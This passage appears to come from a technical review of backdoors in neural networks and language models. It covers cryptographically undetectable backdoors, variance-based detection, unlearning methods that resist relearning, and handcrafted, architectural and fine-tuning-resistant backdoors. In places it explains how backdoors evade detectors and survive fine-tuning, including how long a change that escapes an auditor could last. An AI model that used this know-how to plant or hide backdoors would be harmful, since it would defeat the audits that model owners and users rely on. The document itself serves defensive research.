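Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the earlier backdoor for random Fourier features because people without the key can efficiently find alterations that work at least as well. An undetectable backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the key gives no extra power. They define a backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in output that someone without the key can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the owner uses the key. In their construction, this ratio grows exponentially with n/m.

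This proof is the closest to the idea of hiding in a low-variance direction. Each neuron's first-layer weights count as one sample, so m neurons give m samples in n dimensions. The variance along the secret direction is almost zero instead of 1, and anyone who knew the direction would notice this immediately.

Low variance hides the secret direction only because the auditor has too few samples. With a thousand samples in a million dimensions, the measured variance is exactly zero along at least 999,000 independent directions, even in networks without a backdoor. The secret direction lies almost entirely within the space they span, where whitening is impossible. If the first layer had many more neurons than inputs, the auditor would have enough samples to estimate the variance in every direction, and a direction with almost no variance would stand out.

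Bogdanov and colleagues also calculated how well a simple variance test detects the backdoor. In a network with n inputs and m first-layer neurons, the backdoor lowers the expected sum of the squared first-layer weights from mn to about mn − m. With a million inputs and a thousand neurons, the sum drops by 1,000 from a billion, but it varies by about 45,000 between networks without the backdoor. The test has a small advantage, on the order of √(m/n), and their main theorem shows that no other test can do much better.

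Activation tests would not help here even if the auditor had triggered inputs. The backdoor is designed to give two different inputs nearly the same activation, so the shift Δ that a covariance test is meant to detect is close to zero.

### Classifiers that somebody has already trained

People who download models usually get networks in which every layer has been trained. Choudhary and colleagues proved a theorem about such networks, specifically image classifiers whose last layers are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before.

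Trained weights do not follow a known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues compared the backdoored model with a copy of the original model that had random Gaussian noise added to some of the weights in its last layers. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal. They proved that telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA for any efficient test, even one that uses all the weights.

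They argue that the comparison is fair because the noised copy gives the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs, if the noise is small enough and the original is rarely close to a tie between two answers. Any sound backdoor detector would therefore have to pass the noised copy.

Having the original checkpoint doesn't help an auditor detect the backdoor, because subtracting it leaves either noise or noise with a hidden signal, and the auditor can't tell which. But the subtraction does show that somebody changed the weights, so a platform could refuse models with unexplained changes without deciding whether they contain a backdoor. The theorem leaves open whether an auditor without the original could distinguish the backdoored model from ordinary trained models, which have no added noise.

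The experiments covered nine combinations of three kinds of network and three sets of images, with average attack success rates from 60.8% to 99.6%. Three existing detectors, which search for a trigger that could explain a model's behaviour, had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from noised copies. Guessing could easily produce an advantage that large, because each combination had only ten backdoored models and ten noised copies.

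These models were nevertheless far outside the range where sparse PCA is thought to be hard. The theorem requires θ/k to be well below √(log d / n), where n is the number of weight vectors that the attacker changed. In the experiments, √(log d / n) was at most about 1.3, while θ/k was between 128 and 1,164. Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ does not grow faster than k as networks get larger, which is compatible with the theorem in the limit. But ignoring constants, the signals in the models they tested were still at least about a hundred times too strong.

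An auditor with the original checkpoint could probably have found these backdoors by applying the SVD to the weight difference, which none of the three detectors does. In the ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, the attack changed ten weight vectors of 512 numbers each, and θ was at least 9,200. The strongest term in the difference should therefore be about 12 times larger than noise alone would produce.

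Some of the backdoors lowered ordinary accuracy enough to be noticed. The noised copies' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the originals' on average, but the accuracy of the backdoored ResNet-18 for photographs of house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. The vision transformers, the most modern of the three designs, lost less than 1.5 points. The attack escaped three detectors, but the experiments do not show a backdoor that all efficient tests would miss.

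### How far the proofs reach

When the first results appeared, Ankur Moitra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine, in *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, that the hope was to extend them to deeper and more complicated models. The 2026 papers only partly do this. One requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, and the other compares the backdoored model with a noised copy. Training changes every layer in most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training.

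Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension that covers language models. It relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond the program's behavior. The method is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled code. None of these theorems covers an ordinary language model trained end to end by gradient descent.

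The computational proofs also depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. The black-box theorem needs the weakest assumption, and the results based on sparse PCA have less support than those based on lattices. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that some sparse PCA algorithms are faster than exhaustive search, though still not efficient, and that their proof doesn't give the rate at which the auditor's advantage shrinks. A faster algorithm could expose their backdoors but not those of Bogdanov and colleagues, though it might let outsiders find the same matching pairs as the owner.

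Some auditors can do more than the definitions allow, such as comparing a model with its original checkpoint. This helps when someone has tampered with a clean model. But in the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker trains the model first, so no clean checkpoint exists.

A client who can check the training has a better defence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attacker needs to change only those. The client could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's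 expertise to choose the algorithm.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that runs the model on several noisy versions of each input and averages the answers, so that small alterations no longer matter. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration the key makes. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design the backdoor to need a larger alteration. The defender can add more noise, but that makes the model less accurate.

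The proofs above rely on a clear difference between honest and dishonest training, but an auditor who has only a training set may be unable to tell the two apart. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. If every photograph with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", the square might be an attacker's trigger or a sticker that a road authority uses. More computing power would not help, because the same data could have arisen either way.

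Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues assume it is the strongest feature in the training data, and from this they derive a detection method with a mathematical guarantee. Spectral signatures rely on a large shift, and SPECTRE relies on nearly Gaussian clean activations. An attacker can evade a detector without cryptography by violating its assumption.

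## Are changes in low-variance directions harder to undo?

An owner who cannot find a backdoor may still try to remove it by fine-tuning. There is a mathematical reason to expect removal to be slow along low-variance directions, and experiments on unlearning moderately support that expectation.

### Why fine-tuning moves these directions slowly

Suppose a hidden change has altered a layer's weights by an amount e along one input direction, and fine-tuning is restoring the layer's original responses. For each input, the response is off by e times the activation's position along that direction. If the activations are centred, the average squared error is e²σ², where σ² is the variance along the direction. The slope of this error is 2eσ², so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies e by 1 − 2ησ². After T steps, fine-tuning has undone a share

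1 − (1 − 2ησ²)ᵀ ≈ 1 − exp(−2ησ²T)

of the change. Where activations barely vary, the change causes little error, and training does little to correct it.

Xiao and colleagues state a theorem of the same form for the activations of a language model:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where recovery is the share of an unlearning change that an attacker reverses by relearning (fine-tuning on related material) and c is a positive constant. In the running example, the variance is 100 along the top direction and 0.25 along the low-variance one. If relearning undoes 90% of a change along the top direction in 100 steps, it undoes about 0.6% along the low-variance one in the same time, and needs 40,000 steps to reach 90% there.

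A companion theorem implies that ordinary unlearning moves activations mostly along high-variance directions, where relearning is fastest. Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit both theorems. Unlearning changed activations most along the top components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but it reversed much less of the change along minor components. The pattern was similar for several unlearning methods and for fine-tuning with LoRA adapters.

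The theorem assumes that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights, and that a training step on one input moves the activations of other inputs without favouring any direction. Both assumptions hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks, though Xiao and colleagues argue that they are reasonable when unlearning takes few, small steps. The proof is also incomplete, because it shows that the average squared gradient along a direction grows with σ² but states the exponential rate without deriving it.

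Another appendix has a fuller derivation for the weights of a single linear layer. In that case, the speed of recovery is the product of two quantities. The first is how much the layer's input varies along the direction the change responds to, and the second is how strongly the loss depends on the direction in which the change adds its output. A change can therefore be slow to undo even if its input direction has high variance. This complicates the link with auditing, because a variance test on the layer's output checks for a shift along the output direction. A durable change could respond to a low-variance direction and add its output along a high-variance one.

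By the formula, any change disappears if the attacker trains for long enough. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a separate argument about patient attackers. Along each direction, they divide the variation in activations into a part that texts on the same topic share and a part peculiar to each text. If ρ is the shared fraction of the variance, the signal-to-noise ratio of the relearning gradient over a batch of B texts is about

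√(Bρ/(1 − ρ)).

With 32 texts, that is 17 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.6 when ρ is 0.01. They expect ρ to be close to 1 along top directions, which carry topic and grammar, and close to 0 along minor ones. Gradients from different texts would then cancel along the minor directions, so training on some of the removed facts could not restore the others. But recovery is impossible only if ρ is exactly zero. If ρ is small but positive, larger batches gradually bring out the signal.

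### Minor-component unlearning

Xiao and colleagues turned this analysis into minor-component unlearning (MCU), which adds a step to existing unlearning methods. Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU removes the parts of each activation that lie along the forget set's mean activation and top few principal components. The loss then depends only on the remainder, so it no longer pushes activations directly along the directions that relearning restores fastest.

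In these experiments, MCU removes at most 32 directions from activations with 4,096 dimensions, so its "minor components" are everything outside the top few directions, including many with moderate variance. The weight updates can still indirectly move activations along the top directions. Xiao and colleagues measured only a partial shift towards minor components.

They added MCU to two unlearning methods. RMU pushes activations on the forget set towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks to be at right angles to the original outputs. They ran each with and without CIR, an earlier method that filters shared directions out of the weight updates.

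The three forget sets covered hazardous cybersecurity (203 questions), hazardous biology (144 questions) and the dates of 20th-century events. After unlearning, Xiao and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of each set and tested it on the other 20%. They made 100 passes over the cybersecurity and biology material and 30 over the dates, and recorded the highest smoothed accuracy reached during retraining. Guessing would give about 25%.

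| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, without MCU | Cybersecurity, with MCU | Biology, without MCU | Biology, with MCU | Dates, without MCU | Dates, with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 49.8% | 48.7% | 64.3% | 54.9% |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5% | 43.3% | 47.6% | 39.5% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2% | 31.6% | 29.7% | 26.4% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

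MCU lowered accuracy after relearning in all 12 comparisons, by an average of three percentage points without CIR and six with it. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to the combination of MLP Breaking and CIR, the strongest baseline in the main comparison, lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference. Relearning still brought the model most of the way back to its original accuracy of 57.6%, so avoiding the top directions was not enough to make a fragile method durable.

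A control experiment supports the focus on top directions. When Xiao and colleagues instead removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 36.9% for middle-ranked directions and 37.6% for random ones, about the same as without MCU. Biology accuracy was 29.3% and 29.7%, respectively.

They also report how much accuracy rises during relearning, but this measure overstates MCU's effect. On cybersecurity, MCU reduced the rise from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that reduction came from weaker initial forgetting, because the model with MCU started relearning at 25.9% accuracy and the one without it at 20.2%. For a fairer comparison, they chose checkpoints that started at almost the same accuracy, 23.6% without MCU and 23.9% with it. Relearning raised these to 38.9% and 32.6%. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 29.6% without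 MCU and 25.4% with it. So when initial forgetting is equal, MCU lowers accuracy after relearning by about six points on cybersecurity and four on biology.

These effects are small and were measured on few questions. The 20% held out for testing comes to about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so a difference of 5.6 points is little more than two questions. On biology, some changes to MCU's settings affected the result more than MCU itself did. Removing two directions gave 36.7%, removing four gave 24.3%, and leaving the mean direction in place gave 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU. Cybersecurity results varied less, from 31.3% to 33.3% with two to 32 directions removed. Two other models improved by similar amounts on cybersecurity, Gemma2-9B from 30.3% to 24.3% and Qwen3-8B from 41.7% to 36.4%.

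Sharpness-aware minimisation did better than MCU on cybersecurity. It trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely affect the loss, and it does not choose directions by variance. Adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning to 28.5%. MCU did better on biology (26.4% against 31.4%) and dates (30.9% against 36.9%).

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. Accuracy on cybersecurity reached 35.8% without MCU and 28.7% with it. They call this attacker strictly stronger, but it recovered less cybersecurity accuracy than ordinary relearning did. Anyone who had the original model also wouldn't need to repair the unlearned one.

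Xiao and colleagues did not audit for hidden changes, so their results do not show whether whitening or inspecting the weight difference would reveal the changes MCU made.

### Filtering out what texts share

CIR began with an observation about related facts rather than variance. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated how a small language model's weights would change if it unlearned that the capital of France is Paris. By their measure, the same update would disrupt the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly as the fact about Paris, because the two sentences produce very similar activations. Much of the unlearning therefore damages something the facts share, such as the idea of a capital city. An attacker who trains the model on other capitals repairs the shared part, which also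 restores the fact about Paris.

CIR is designed to leave the shared part unchanged. For each feed-forward block, it finds the top principal components of the input activations and of the gradients coming back from the output. It removes 24 activation components and 36 gradient components, along with the means, and builds the weight update from what remains. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and Yang found that CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline did on hazardous biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, while disrupting general performance one-thirtieth as much.

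Those ratios are large partly because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy on such questions can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so a factor of 80 means the best baseline lowered it by about half a point. The tests by Xiao and colleagues give a better sense of scale. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking cut accuracy after relearning on cybersecurity from 55.8% to 37.2%, more than three times the further reduction from MCU.

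Sondej and Yang offer a different explanation for why unlearning fails to last. In 50 runs, they noted when unlearning had raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.1%. Relearning usually reversed the forgetting after that point, but not the forgetting before it. On this account, a change is easy to undo if it damages something that the attacker's training data also use, and variance matters only because the directions that many texts share tend to have high variance.

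The two explanations usually give the same prediction, but they would differ for a low-variance direction that many texts depend on. Such directions may be common, since Salfati found that GPT-2 needs hundreds of very low-variance directions to predict text well. Damage along one of them would be slow to undo according to the variance formula, but quick to undo if recovery speed depends on how many texts rely on the direction.

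*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) comes closer to testing variance itself. The method takes the SVD of each weight matrix's gradient on the forget set, and weakens the top 512 directions in proportion to their strength instead of removing them. Before that, it trains a temporary adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, because unlearning has little to act on when the model normally suppresses that behaviour.

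The RepSelect experiments covered three models and five forget sets, two of which targeted behaviours (encouraging animal abuse and flattering the user) instead of facts. Every method had the same small limit on how much it could disrupt the model in general. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answer after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines, with a median of 10. Here too, some baselines had barely changed the model before relearning began, because they reached the disruption limit early.

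RepSelect was less durable for behaviours than for facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a correct answer about hazardous biology was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 during relearning. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of a harmful answer about animals doubled from 0.090 to 0.183. These probabilities are per token, so small reductions compound over the length of an answer. Sondej and colleagues calculate that lowering each token's probability by 13% leaves a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability.

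The experiment most relevant to variance restricted the update to one band of directions at a time. Lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it. In Qwen3.5-9B, higher-variance bands were initially better at removing harmful answers about animals, but relearning then undid more of their effect. The experiment ranked directions by the forget set's gradient, which only approximates activation variance. The top 50 directions in this ranking overlapped by 65% with the top 50 principal components of the activations.

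Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and concentrated every training step on the directions it had used. This attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did in all four comparisons.

By one of their measurements, low-variance directions are less specific to the removed subject than high-variance ones. Forget texts varied about four times as much as ordinary texts on related subjects along the top directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the bottom ones. This lower specificity helps an auditor who has the original checkpoint, because an always-on change along a low-variance direction must be large to have much effect. In the running example, a ratio of 1.35 lowers the required norm only from 2 to about 1.7.

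RepSelect may also leave a recognisable pattern in the weight difference. When Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the forget set, about 34% of the change they analysed lay along the top 50 activation directions. The share was 33% to 41% for the baseline unlearning methods, but only about 6% for RepSelect. The version of RepSelect they now recommend divides each direction of the update by approximately its variance on ordinary data, which a whitened test also divides by. An auditor with the original checkpoint could check whether an unusually small share of the weight difference lies along the top directions. Sondej and colleagues did not try this, and further fine-tuning would blur the pattern.

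The agreement between MCU, CIR and RepSelect is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Sondej and Yang worked on both CIR and RepSelect, and Xiao and colleagues used CIR's datasets, evaluation method and unlearning loss. Each group also tested its own method.

### How durable is durable?

Designers' own tests have been a poor guide to how well a method resists tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods last several hundred steps. It adds that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that rate, the 40,000 steps in the running example might cost a few hundred dollars, which would deter few determined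 attackers.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of attack settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one.

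Defences did better against a weaker attack, which fine-tuned the model for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for that attack, the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the tuned defences they retested brought the score below 0.82.

These models had learned to refuse harmful requests but still had the knowledge to answer them. MCU, CIR and RepSelect try to remove the knowledge, so these results don't show that they would fail too. But they have not been tested with a comparable search. Xiao and colleagues used one relearning procedure for their main results, and a method that withstands one set of attack settings may fail under another.

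Factors other than low variance can also make a backdoor hard to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors aligned with ordinary training persisted at a rate of over 99% through later fine-tuning.

Truly removing the information does not guarantee slow recovery either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information in a released model cannot provide such a guarantee by itself. Two sets of weights can give the same output for every input and still learn at different speeds, because gradient descent depends on how the weights represent the function. As an extreme case, they constructed a model whose internal representation contained no information about the correct answers but which recovered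 them in a single training step.

Rosati and colleagues also tested this on two existing models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology and the other on unfiltered data. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%, so filtering seemed to have slowed learning. They then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged, and fine-tuning then brought it to 69.3%. The opposite rescaling slowed the unfiltered model, which needed 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60%, more than the 150 the filtered model had needed before rescaling.

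Much of the apparent resistance came from the scale of the weights and could be changed without altering what the model did. Filtering may still have had some effect. On questions held out from training, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model in its original form. Each condition was run only three times.

The same weakness applies to low-variance directions. The recovery formula assumes plain gradient descent and uses σ² measured on whatever scale the released model has. If rescaling gives a direction more variance, fine-tuning can reverse a change along it faster. Neither of the two attacks that Xiao and colleagues tried included rescaling. If their argument about cancelling gradients holds, the cancellation would still protect the change, because rescaling does not alter how much of the variation is shared across texts.

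Rescaling a layer's activations would not hide the change from an accurately whitened test. Any invertible linear rescaling alters the shift and the clean covariance together, so the length of the shift in clean standard deviations stays the same. The scale of the weights can still affect how slowly fine-tuning undoes a low-variance change.

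## Cases that bear on both finding and undoing

Low variance makes a hidden change slow to undo but easier for a whitened test to detect. In the running example, where the clean variances are 100 and 0.25, both effects are a factor of 400. Fine-tuning that reverses 90% of a change along the top direction reverses about 0.6% of one along the low-variance direction, and it would need 400 times as many steps to reach 90% there. A 10-unit shift that affects 5% of the inputs adds 0.0475 to the whitened variance along the top direction and 19 along the low-variance direction.

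This comparison is an inference from two separate lines of research, and neither Xiao and colleagues nor the designers of whitened tests make it. The amount of fine-tuning a change survives and the strength of the signal it produces are both inversely proportional to the clean variance. If the length of the shift and the share of affected inputs stay the same, a change that survives twice as much fine-tuning also produces twice as strong a signal. In the table, 100 steps are assumed to undo 90% of a change along the top direction.

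| Clean variance along the shift | Steps to undo 90% | Variance after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 670 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.75 |
| 0.25 | 40,000 | 20 |

An auditor who has 7,680 suspect samples in 768 dimensions and knows the clean covariance exactly can detect a whitened variance above about 1.32. A change that escapes this auditor would therefore last at most about 670 steps. If the auditor instead has to estimate the clean covariance from 1,536 samples, an undetectable change could last about 5,200 steps.

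All of this requires a sample that includes affected inputs and a good estimate of the clean covariance. Without affected inputs, the signal disappears, but the change is just as durable. The calculation also assumes that the direction the change responds to has about the same variance as the direction in which it shifts the activations.

In real cases, the durability and visibility of a hidden change also depend on things other than variance. The table sorts the cases by their results in particular tests, so a better detector or longer fine-tuning could change where some of them belong.

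| | Easier to undo | Hard to undo by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to find** | An unlearning edit of nearly rank one | Backdoors in neurons that clean inputs leave inactive; backdoors in a network's design; greatly enlarged singular values |
| **Hard to find** | Backdoors made by editing weights directly, in one of two tests; undetectable backdoors in models of sufficiently simple tasks | A backdoor based on sparse PCA, in some image classifiers |

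### Durable changes that leave a trace

A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input is an extreme case of a low-variance direction, since its variance on those inputs is zero. Such dormant neurons do not affect any clean answer, so fine-tuning on clean data provides no signal for correcting their weights. *Fine-Pruning* shows that backdoors tend to use these neurons. In the defence it proposes, the owner runs the network on clean inputs, removes ("prunes") the least active neurons until accuracy begins to drop, and then fine-tunes what is left, without needing to know the trigger.

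The experiments covered the road-sign backdoor and two others. One made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a chosen person, and the other made a speech recogniser misclassify spoken digits when a noise was present. Each backdoor also had a version designed to survive pruning by using the same neurons as the network's ordinary behaviour.

| Backdoor | Success with no defence | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
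|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, adapted | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits, adapted | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, adapted | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The figures for road signs are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Pruning alone worked well against the ordinary backdoors but poorly against the adapted ones. By the time it disabled the adapted face backdoor, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning should work better against the adapted backdoors than the ordinary ones, because clean inputs activate the neurons that the adapted ones use, but dormancy explains only some of the results. On road signs, fine-tuning left the adapted backdoor with a success rate of 41.9%, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary one. On spoken digits,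 however, the adapted backdoor kept the higher rate, at 52.0% compared with 43.5%. Fine-tuning also completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, although that backdoor used dormant neurons.

Pruning removes a backdoor without identifying it. The success rates of the ordinary backdoors fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, many of which responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Untampered networks also have many dormant neurons, so an auditor who treated them as evidence of tampering would constantly raise false alarms. A triggered input would be much better evidence, because it activates neurons that are normally inactive.

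Some backdoors survive even training from scratch. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put the backdoor in the network's design, meaning how its layers connect and what each one computes, so a weight difference contains no trace of it. An image classifier with such a design was 80.2% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.0% accurate, no better than chance, on pictures with a small checkerboard in the corner.

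The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the network on a different task, face recognition. The checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance, about an eighth of its normal level. Two backdoors placed in the weights of other copies had no effect after the same reset and retraining.

To keep working whatever the weights are, this backdoor needs a path from the original image to a late part of the network, and a person reading the model's code can look for that path. Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that this is harder in networks designed by automatic search, whose connections are often difficult for people to follow. The backdoor also does not always survive training, since in some of their designs the network learned to cancel it.

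A change can also resist fine-tuning by making training unstable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a safeguard for models that anyone can download. Its method, spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates then breaks the model, and rates low enough to avoid this are too low to teach it anything.

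A test of the method used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without the safeguard, relearning raised the model's accuracy above 60% within about 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. When the safeguard multiplied the top 25 singular values of five layers by 10,000, every run at each of five learning rates collapsed, and accuracy stayed around 20%. Scores on general benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point, even when the factor was a billion.

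Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide the change or test whether an auditor could find it, but it would be hard to miss. An auditor with only the weights would see extra layers and singular values thousands of times larger than usual. An owner would notice when trying to fine-tune the model, because the method blocks harmless training as well.

They also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training by making the model larger. In a small language model with every layer altered, this took about four times as many parameters for a factor of 100,000 and ten times as many for a factor of 10 million. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead combine the altered layers with the ones that compensate for them. The method therefore protects well against accidental removal of a safeguard, but much less well against someone who understands what was done.

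### Backdoors that detectors missed

Most of the backdoors in the earlier experiments came from training on doctored examples. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin instead edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly. Their backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than about three percentage points.

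Several detectors missed the handcrafted backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would push every image into one class. Among backdoored models that read handwritten digits, it flagged only 10% when the trigger was large and the backdoor worked more than 98% of the time. It flagged none when the trigger was smaller and the backdoor worked 93% of the time. A statistical analysis of the weights also found little difference between edited and unedited models. Another test, which compares the curvature of the training loss on clean and triggered images, exposed backdoors made by poisoning but not the handcrafted ones.

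Hong and colleagues did not try a whitened test or apply the SVD to a weight difference, though either might have worked. At the neurons they altered, the activations from clean and triggered inputs barely overlapped. A whitened test is meant to detect that kind of separation, but the auditor would need some triggered inputs. An auditor with the original checkpoint could see which weights had changed.

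Studies conflict on how easily a backdoor can be removed. In their own tests, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the models for five epochs (passes through the data) on clean images of the same kind, and the backdoor's success rate stayed between 88% and 100%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left it between 81% and 96%. But when Bober-Irizar and colleagues put a handcrafted backdoor in a classifier of German road signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones, the backdoor disappeared after one epoch. A backdoor made by poisoning faded more slowly.

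The difference between the tasks may explain this. Hong and colleagues protected their backdoors by keeping the altered neurons almost inactive on clean inputs, so that fine-tuning would not change them. Neurons that are inactive on German signs may respond to Belgian ones, and then fine-tuning can change them. The backdoor that vanished was also built by a different team, and their version was weaker to begin with. On CIFAR-10, its trigger reduced accuracy to 19.6%, compared with 10.1% for poisoning. At most, these tests show that handcrafted backdoors can be easy to remove when the owner trains the model for a new task.

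### Removing a backdoor without finding it

There is a stronger argument that some backdoors can be removed even though they are impossible to detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this kind of removal to hand-washing, which gets rid of germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

They start from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. The user can instead have it add randomly shifted numbers, then combine the answers so that the shifts cancel. Each attempt involves three additions, so it fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new shifts and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

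Similarly, a backdoored model is accurate on average but wrong on inputs the attacker chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy, but the supplier can get any return approved by making a tiny alteration, such as a different abbreviation in the address. If the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, the authority can work out the answer for a suspicious return without relying on what the model outputs for that return. It uses the model's answers at random points that are mathematically related to the return. Each point looks like an ordinary input, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect the model's answers there.

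This differs from averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near one input without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy, and then the averaged answer is wrong too. Answers at random points from the whole range of ordinary inputs are much harder to corrupt, because getting many of them wrong would make the model visibly inaccurate.

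Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for linear functions and polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs, they can produce an entire cleaned model instead of correcting one answer at a time. They count a method as successful if the model or answer it produces is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. None of the methods uses the weights, so neither the variance of the activations nor the size of the weight difference affects them.

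The guarantees require only assumptions about the suspect model that the owner can check, but they also require strong assumptions about the task. The owner must know that the correct answers roughly follow a simple rule of the right kind, and nobody knows such a rule for recognising photographs or writing text. The paper also proves that no method of this sort can work for every distribution of data. Its results, which it calls preliminary, are best seen as proof that removal does not always require detection.

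### Hard to find and hard to undo

*Fine-Pruning* warns that an attacker who supplies a model also chooses the starting point for any later fine-tuning, and might choose one from which training never removes the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such starting points exist in the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors. Anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The new network has one more layer and is larger by a constant factor. It is so redundant that altering any single weight does not change any answer, so the gradient is zero for every loss that depends on the answers.

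This kind of durability would be easy to notice, because fine-tuning would have no effect. Adding random noise to all the weights might also defeat it, since the proof covers only changes to one weight at a time. *Fine-Pruning* suggests such noise as a stronger defence and points out that enough of it must erase any backdoor, because that amounts to training from scratch.

The backdoors based on digital signatures can survive fine-tuning without being rebuilt. Clean inputs do not contain valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks for them gives the same output on every clean input, and training has nothing to correct there. But somebody who reads the weights may be able to spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors that are undetectable even to an auditor with the weights can also survive gradient descent.

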